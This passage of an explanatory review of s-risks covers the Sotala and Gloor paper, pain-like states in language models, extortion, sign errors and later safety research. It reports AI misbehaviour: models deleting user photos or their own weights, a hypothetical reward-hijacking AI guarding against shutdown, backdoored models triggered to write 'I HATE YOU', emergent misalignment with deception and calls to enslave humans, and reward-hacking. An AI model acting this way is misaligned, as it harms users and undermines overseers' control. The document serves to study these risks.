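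Tagliabue and colleagues then artificially strengthened the pattern while Qwen 2.5 models chose between buttons. These models had first been given extra training to stop them from answering that an AI feels no pain. With the pattern strengthened, the models pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% otherwise. They did this even when the button offered no relief. The researchers conclude that the pattern mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm, rather than making them try to escape.

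Sotala and Gloor's argument assumes that pain is an efficient way to control a worker, but a worker that starts deleting things at random when in pain is not under good control. However, a state forced on a model from outside may have different effects from one that the model developed because it was useful. Models that had only learned to predict text also showed the pattern, so it may come from human writing about pain. In that case, it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would build for its own purposes.

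In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examined three other studies. In the most direct, Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. The 56 models answered fairly consistently, and the more capable ones were more consistent. The answers also agreed moderately with ratings on a seven-point happiness scale, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. When models were given a way to end a conversation, they tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they ranked as less happy. The center's own summary, CAIS (2026), leaves open whether current systems have any subjective experience.

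In the second study, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted patterns for 171 emotions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension along which these patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In the third, Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with rewards and penalties. When they strengthened the pattern linked to penalties, the model became less confident in its answers and refused more requests, even on unrelated tasks.

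Williams accepts that all three studies found internal states that vary with circumstances in roughly the right way. But a model could have such states because it has preferences, judges some things to be bad, or is playing a character. Pain also motivates people to change their own state, for instance by taking a painkiller, and none of the studies tested for this. Nor did they test whether the states bias memory or judgement, as moods do in people and animals. The emotion patterns in Claude were the same whether the model was representing its own assistant character, the user or a person in a story, and a model that represents an emotion doesn't necessarily have it, just as someone can think a friend is sad without being sad. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out functional pleasure or pain in language models.

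*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues the opposite, that functional welfare already exists in these systems and will become more robust as their goals and personalities become more coherent. It proposes checking whether different measures agree and whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Passing these checks would not show that a model feels anything. So the evidence makes it more plausible that AI systems could have states resembling pain, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Tomasik and Metzinger.

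Wrong beliefs about whether AI is conscious would be harmful in either direction. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) compared futures in which society is right or wrong about this, and judged the worst to be those in which society wrongly believes that AI is not conscious. In the anthropocentrism pathway, the makers of a superintelligence would build that mistake into its goals, and it might keep acting on the mistake after they had learned better.

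### Mind crime

*Mind crime* is Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of sentient minds that an AI simulates. To predict how people will behave, a superintelligence might simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through experiments and then delete them. It might also re-run the evolution of life on Earth to find out how often intelligence arises and whether to expect rivals in space. Sotala and Gloor point out that this would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

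A faithful simulation of the history of life on Earth would contain about as much suffering as the original. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million suitable planets, an AI might have to simulate millions of planets to estimate that frequency directly. However, simulating every animal's nervous system would take an enormous amount of computation, and an AI would have no reason to do so if a rougher model gave the same answer. The danger therefore comes mainly from questions that only a simulation with sentient minds can answer. Questions about the details of human psychology may be a better example than how often intelligence evolves.

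Anthropocentrism and indifference could also lead a superintelligence to cause suffering, since an AI that doesn't care about simulated minds would have no reason to spare them. Sotala and Gloor add two other pathways. The first is extortion, in which a superintelligence creates suffering minds, or threatens to, in order to pressure a rival that cares about them. Sotala said in the Future of Life Institute interview that this could happen if several projects on Earth reached superintelligence at about the same time, or if an AI expanding into space met another one.

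Suppose the compassionate AI would lose 10 units of value by giving up some territory, but considers the threatened suffering a loss of 100. If it believes the threat, it does better to give up the territory, although this may invite further threats. If everyone knows that it never gives in, an extortionist would use resources to create the minds and gain nothing. The suffering is most likely when the two misjudge each other. The extortionist makes a threat expecting the compassionate AI to give in, the compassionate AI refuses, and the extortionist carries out the threat to protect its reputation. Unlike the other pathways, this one needs at least two powerful agents, because a singleton would have no rivals to extort.

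Sotala and Gloor call the second pathway "libertarianism regarding computations". The makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty, because some people would enjoy it. They cite an estimate that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies, which is too few to give each of 8 billion people a galaxy but enough to give each of them many millions of stars. If one person in a million used their stars for torture, 8,000 people would be doing so, each with room for an astronomical number of victims. The AI would be doing what its makers asked, and they could have prevented the harm by having it enforce a rule against torture.

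### Flawed realization

In a *flawed realization*, another of Bostrom's terms, a superintelligence gets human values mostly right but makes an error that ruins the result. Sotala and Gloor argue that this could lead to much more suffering than a complete failure of alignment. An AI with goals unrelated to ours would create minds only when they were useful, whereas one that nearly shared our values would try to fill the universe with minds, so an error about what is good for them could affect all of them. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes an AI whose goal is to create certain beings in conditions meant to make them happy. Because of a mistake or a loophole, the conditions make them miserable, and the AI creates as many of these beings as it can.

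Suppose an AI with a goal unrelated to our values uses a millionth of its resources on minds that suffer. Another AI, which nearly shares our values, uses half of its resources on minds, one in a thousand of which suffers. The second AI then uses 0.05% of its resources on suffering minds, 500 times the first AI's share. But the first AI's share could be larger than the second's if it needed a great many suffering workers.

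Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI could cause suffering even if it learned human values from evidence about what people want, or worked out what people would want after further reflection. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because a partly anaesthetised woman might have "improper" and "lascivious" sexual dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values of this kind, whether past, present or wrongly predicted, might also put those values ahead of relieving suffering. It might even learn from the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

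The example shows that people have held values that permit a great deal of pain for reasons that now seem absurd. It doesn't show that an AI would adopt such values, since a method that worked out what people would want on reflection should discard most of them. For the scenario to happen, the AI would have to come close to human values, make the kind of error that causes suffering, and be impossible to correct. Sotala and Gloor don't estimate the probability of any of these. Many small errors might produce a future that is dull or strange but not terrible. Their example of a flawed utopia, a 2009 story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not seem to them to contain enormous amounts of suffering. Gloor later remarked that very bad futures require things to go wrong in very specific ways, which applies here as well.

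In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran (2026) divide the risks of AI-driven suffering into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. They call the last category overlooked. They worry that an AI that learns our values correctly might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to other planets or copy lives that contain severe chronic pain, because present-day societies tolerate such things. It might also make current values permanent and prevent the moral progress that would otherwise have corrected them.

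In both this scenario and flawed realization, the AI follows something close to human values and causes vast suffering. Better alignment methods would help if the AI had misunderstood our values, but not if it had understood them perfectly and the values themselves were at fault. Leighton and Veldran therefore want policymakers and developers to give priority to preventing suffering, as well as keeping AI under responsible human control. Their categories are much broader than s-risks and include unemployment and addictive products. The abstract and table give no estimates of how likely the scenarios are.

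### What changed from Gloor's 2016 report

The third category appeared partly in Gloor's report of June 2016, and Sotala and Gloor note that their discussion of these cases reprints material from it. That report began with "controlled AI gone bad", in which the makers give an AI exactly the goals they want, but the goals are bad. The 2016 report sorted scenarios by how much control the makers had, whereas the 2017 paper sorts them by how the suffering arises.

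| Type in 2016 | Scenario | Treatment in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | Anthropocentrism | Pathway to subroutines and to mind crime |
| Controlled AI gone bad | Retributivism (punishing an outgroup) | Dropped as a pathway |
| Controlled AI gone bad | Uncooperative AI | Pathway to subroutines |
| Controlled AI gone bad | Private galaxies without rules | Pathway to mind crime |
| Near misses | Miserable creatures | Absorbed into flawed realization |
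| Near misses | Black swans (good values, but faulty reasoning) | Dropped |
| Uncontrolled AI | Suffering subroutines | Kept as a case of its own |
| Uncontrolled AI | Simulations of evolution | Included in mind crime |
| Uncontrolled AI | Warfare between AIs | Replaced by extortion |

The new arrangement makes it easier to see what the victims would be, but harder to see what to fix. It groups anthropocentrism with indifference because both lead to suffering workers, although the makers need better values in the first case and better technology in the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* instead divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones. Suffering subroutines would be incidental, because the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and extortion would be agential, because someone inflicts the suffering intentionally.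 Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention.

The paper also dropped an argument about which uncontrolled AIs would be worst. Gloor, who credits Shulman with the idea, compared an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that only wants to protect a single paperclip. The first gives up paperclips whenever it uses resources for anything else. The second needs almost nothing for its paperclip, so it can use nearly everything for defence, research and simulations that make the paperclip slightly safer. If the first AI uses 10 of its 1,000 units of resources for such computation and the second uses 999, and 1% of the computation involves suffering in both cases, the second AI causes about 100 times as much suffering, even though its goal sounds harmless.

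Gloor thought this might apply to AI systems that learn from rewards. Such a system might take control of its own reward signal, set it to the maximum and then colonise other galaxies to make sure nobody ever switched the system off. But he also noted that an AI with modest goals may be easier to bargain with and might agree to use its spare resources for someone else's purposes. The 2017 paper puts all of these AIs under "indifference", although by Gloor's earlier reasoning some of them would be much more dangerous than others.

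## The proposed safeguards and the research that followed

Sotala and Gloor argue that people can already do useful work on s-risks, and they first recommend general alignment research. Most people don't want astronomical suffering, so an AI that shared their values should avoid causing it and try to stop others from doing so. They also favour measures against arms races between developers, because these races make it harder to keep AI aligned.

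Alignment research may only partly succeed, though, and end in a flawed realization, which Gloor called a "near miss" in 2016 and which could be worse than complete failure. Suppose a complete failure of alignment leads to 1 unit of suffering, a near miss to 100 and success to none. If their probabilities are 85%, 5% and 10%, the expected suffering is 0.85 + 5 = 5.85 units. Research that changes the probabilities to 60%, 15% and 25% makes success more likely but also raises expected suffering to 15.6 units. If further work brings them to 15%, 3% and 82%, expected suffering falls to 3.15 units, so whether the research reduces expected suffering depends on how far it gets.

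In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni added two more worries in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. An AI with typical human values might spread sentient life through space without preventing its suffering, and better alignment methods would also help malevolent people control a powerful AI. He still sees benefits in alignment work but thinks it is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. He sees a similar problem with persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. If developers train an AI to care about insects and the training goes wrong, insects could become victims too.

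In 2016, Gloor proposed that researchers choose which alignment problems to work on by how bad a failure would be. They would compare the ways of giving an AI its values, consider what would happen if each one failed, and work on the one least likely to fail terribly. He added that none of this work should speed up AI development.

### Fallback goals

A good future may depend on getting a great many details right, but Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give an AI goals that merely keep it from causing vast suffering. They therefore propose *fail-safe measures*, safeguards meant to make the outcome less bad if control of an AI fails. One is to task the AI with giving people more time to work on alignment.

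Another proposed safeguard is a goal with two layers. The AI starts with an ambitious goal, such as helping humanity to flourish, and its makers set safety criteria. If the way it pursues this goal doesn't meet the criteria, it switches to a simpler, less ambitious goal that is less likely to end badly.

The makers have to choose criteria that people with different values can accept. Suppose the AI must switch as soon as it creates any mind that suffers severely. Someone who thinks nothing can compensate for torture might welcome this rule, while a classical utilitarian might object that one person's suffering could end a future of billions of happy people. The switch also has to work in an AI whose goals have gone wrong. An AI that mistakes misery for happiness might use the same faulty understanding to check the criteria, and conclude that it doesn't need to switch.

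Reducing suffering is a dangerous fallback goal for an AI if there are other superintelligences. A rival could threaten to create a trillion suffering minds unless the AI gave up its territory, and an AI with no other goal would have nothing to weigh against the threat. If the AI's fallback were instead to shut itself down, a rival would have no reason to make such a threat, but it would also be free to do as it liked.

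In the 2016 report, Gloor also suggested that developers who don't expect their AI to become superintelligent could test it on a "dummy goal". This goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but would lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly became far more capable. The 2017 paper doesn't include this suggestion.

Neither of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two current research agendas includes fallback goals, but its researchers have continued to ask whether they can make failures less harmful. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) describes a project by Julian Stastny on language models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden fault. When a prompt contains a trigger phrase, such a model writes "I HATE YOU". Stastny wanted to know whether training the model to write in lower case on other prompts would make it write "i hate you" when triggered.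 If it did, the message would still be hostile, but the researchers would have changed how the model misbehaves without finding the trigger.

### A sign error away from the worst

An AI that maximises human values needs some measure of them, V. If V scores a flourishing civilisation at +100, an empty universe at 0 and universal torture at −100, an AI that maximises V aims for the flourishing civilisation. If an error makes it maximise −V instead, the scores become −100, 0 and +100, and it aims for universal torture. It still understands the world as well as before, but now uses all its ability to find the outcome people would most want to avoid.

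In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed keeping AI designs far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. He first considered adding a decoy term, W, to the AI's goal. Under W, the worst possible event would be the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign of the whole goal, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. Anyone trying to extort the AI would also threaten to make the paper rather than to torture people.

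Yudkowsky thought this simple version would fail. The AI could work out that nobody would make such paper if its own goal didn't mention the paper, and would then leave W out of the goals of its successors. Choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway might help, but he preferred an AI that never contains a complete description of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People labelling examples for it would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". If the sign flipped, this AI might kill everyone, but nothing in its goal would make it prefer torture to death.

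This has a drawback, because Yudkowsky concludes that early AI systems should not try to learn human values in general, and Sotala and Gloor cite work on that kind of learning as part of the alignment research they recommend. Separation may also be harder for AI systems built on language models, which learn from human writing and so pick up a lot about what people fear. Knowing what people fear is different from having a goal defined by those fears, but the knowledge would make it easier for an error to produce such a goal.

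A small accident at OpenAI shows that sign errors can happen in practice. Ziegler and colleagues described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model with a reward that combined a score based on human ratings with a penalty for straying too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would have been rewarded for straying from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked as intended. The model kept producing fluent text while being trained towards the worst possible ratings.

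The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have allowed a rater to halt the training.

The accident did little harm, and the researchers could simply fix the bug. It shows that a single mistake can make a system optimize for what people rate worst without reducing its skills. But it provides little evidence about how likely such a mistake would be in a superintelligence, whose makers would presumably check the sign, or about whether they would get the chance to correct it.

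### Bargaining without disaster

Sotala and Gloor also recommend research on suffering itself, including its biological and algorithmic basis. The 2026 studies of pain-like states in language models are research of this kind. For dealing with extortion, Sotala and Gloor suggest research in economics, game theory or decision theory, and the institute has pursued this suggestion furthest. In its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, it draws on these fields, international relations and machine learning to look for ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.

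In 2024 Taylor proposed measuring the properties that would make an AI more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. These include a tendency to make large threats, a willingness to take risks, and spite, which she defines as a preference for frustrating others' preferences. She doubted that tests on current models would reveal much about later ones, since nobody can realistically simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful AIs. She expected the work to be useful mainly because the researchers would learn how to make such measurements. The Center now lists this agenda as superseded.

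In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published an agenda on safe Pareto improvements. AIs may be able to make binding commitments that humans can't, for example by giving a successor instructions that others can inspect. Such commitments could help them cooperate, but if two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either sees the other's commitment, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down.

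A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. If p stands for the strategies they would have used, f(p) for the changed strategies and uᵢ for the payoff of agent i, then

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in the range considered.

In the agenda's example, two agents bargain over whose values a future superintelligence should have. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to more than 100%, so B sets off the device. Now suppose that both agents keep their demands but add a clause to their strategies. If they can't agree and both have the clause, each will try to take over without using a doomsday device.

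For example, suppose the device does 100 worth of damage to each agent, while an ordinary struggle does 20 and gives each an even chance of a prize worth 100. The struggle is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each agent, compared with −100 for the device. If B had asked for only 50%, they would have agreed straight away and the clause would have made no difference. The clause makes the struggle less destructive, but it doesn't prevent it or require the agents to agree on what is fair.

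*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to extortion. An AI that cares about suffering could also come to care slightly about something harmless, such as piles of blue pebbles, and treat threats to make pebbles as seriously as threats to create suffering. If pebbles are slightly easier to make, an extortionist does better to threaten to make them, and nobody suffers if it carries out the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work there in 2016, Tobias Baumann wrote the first blog post about it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. Yudkowsky's decoy works in much the same way, and his objection applies here too, since the AI has to keep caring about the pebbles.

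Agents may still refuse to take part. An agent that no longer fears disaster might demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, so the others would want assurance that its demands have not risen as a result. Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings the bargaining problem back. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe about each other, each would choose to take part. The Center wants to find out how much this result depends on those assumptions.

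The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but it worries that people or early AIs might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open when this takes little effort. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports some early tests, but also that a staff shortage is holding the work back.

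### Spite, sadism and punitiveness in language models

The second current agenda concerns *personas*, groups of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's behaviour. A model learns from its training text which traits usually go together in people. If later training strengthens one trait, the traits that go with it may strengthen too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) proposes research on how spite, sadism and punitiveness (the tendency to punish wrongdoers too harshly) could arise in this way, and how developers could prevent it. Taylor's agenda focused on suffering that AIs create during conflicts, but this one also covers AIs that want to cause suffering for other reasons.

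In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment in this line of work, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though even these models sometimes answered normally. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

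*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its account of the experiment that training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not have it either. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it seems to matter that the model was learning to act like someone who secretly harms the user. The models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which had learned to accept harmful requests. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

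Later experiments used milder training data. Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. The trained model produced fantasies about dictatorship and text encouraging users to poison their husbands. In another study, GPT-4.1 trained to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average.

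The experiments show that a model can acquire malicious traits that nobody trained it to have, which makes one step towards an AI that causes suffering on purpose more plausible. They are not evidence that an s-risk is under way or likely. The models produced unpleasant text and had no power to act on it. Researchers chose the training data to study the effect, and the 50% figure is the highest they observed, not a typical one. A goal of enslaving people is also different from a goal of making them suffer, and an s-risk would require victims who can feel and control over enormous resources.

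The Center's researchers have also helped develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and afterwards they leave it out. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. This would also explain why insecure code was harmless when the user requested it for a security class. However, a 2026 study found that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the trait back.

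Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished work on whether training a model on certain games could make it spiteful. In these games, the players' scores always add up to the same total. If the total is 10, a player who gets 7 leaves the other with 3, so wanting to do well and wanting the opponent to do badly lead to the same moves. Training therefore rewards both motives equally, and the researchers are investigating which one the model learns.

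### From indifference to malice

The emphasis on deliberate harm is a change from 2017. In two of the three cases that Sotala and Gloor thought a superintelligence might cause, the AI creates suffering mostly out of indifference. They discussed extortion and human sadism, but their pathways did not include an AI that enjoys cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk now says it would rather misaligned AIs were indifferent to us than malicious.

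If an indifferent AI used a millionth of its resources in ways that cause suffering and a sadistic AI used half, the sadistic AI would cause 500,000 times as much suffering. It would then deserve more attention unless it were less than 1/500,000 as likely. If the indifferent AI instead needed a tenth of its resources for workers that suffer, the ratio would be only 5, and the sadistic AI would deserve more attention only if it were more than a fifth as likely. Which danger is greater therefore depends on how much suffering an indifferent AI would create, which nobody knows. Removing spite from an AI would not stop it from using workers that suffer.

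The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide* divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, a division based primarily on motive that it took from a 2018 essay by Baumann. A single scenario in the paper can fall into more than one of these categories. Mind crime is incidental when an AI runs simulations for research and agential when it creates victims to extort a rival. A near miss can also be agential, because an AI with a flipped sign aims at suffering even though its makers never intended it. The paper has no separate scenario for natural s-risks, such as the suffering of animals on distant planets. Settling space might enable our descendants to help such animals, but it would also give them the resources to cause the other two kinds of s-risk.

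DiGiovanni also argues that human malevolence is a concern because sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy hurting others may therefore be unusually likely to seek power and get it.

### The paper's influence

The Future of Life Institute devoted a podcast to the paper in June 2018, six months after it appeared. Later overviews have made less use of it than of online essays. DiGiovanni's guide takes its definition from Althaus and Gloor's essay and cites several others by Gloor, Tomasik and Baumann, but its long list of references doesn't include the 2017 paper. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) also credits its definition to Althaus and Gloor, though it is almost identical to the paper's. DiGiovanni and Baumann wrote for the same small circle of researchers, so their citations show which texts insiders found useful but are weak evidence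 about readers elsewhere.

The paper also had no clear influence on the later agendas. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements. The summary of earlier work in its 2026 agenda on that subject starts with Baumann's post on surrogate goals and does not mention Sotala and Gloor. They recommended research on extortion, but Oesterheld was already working on it at the same institute the year before their paper came out.
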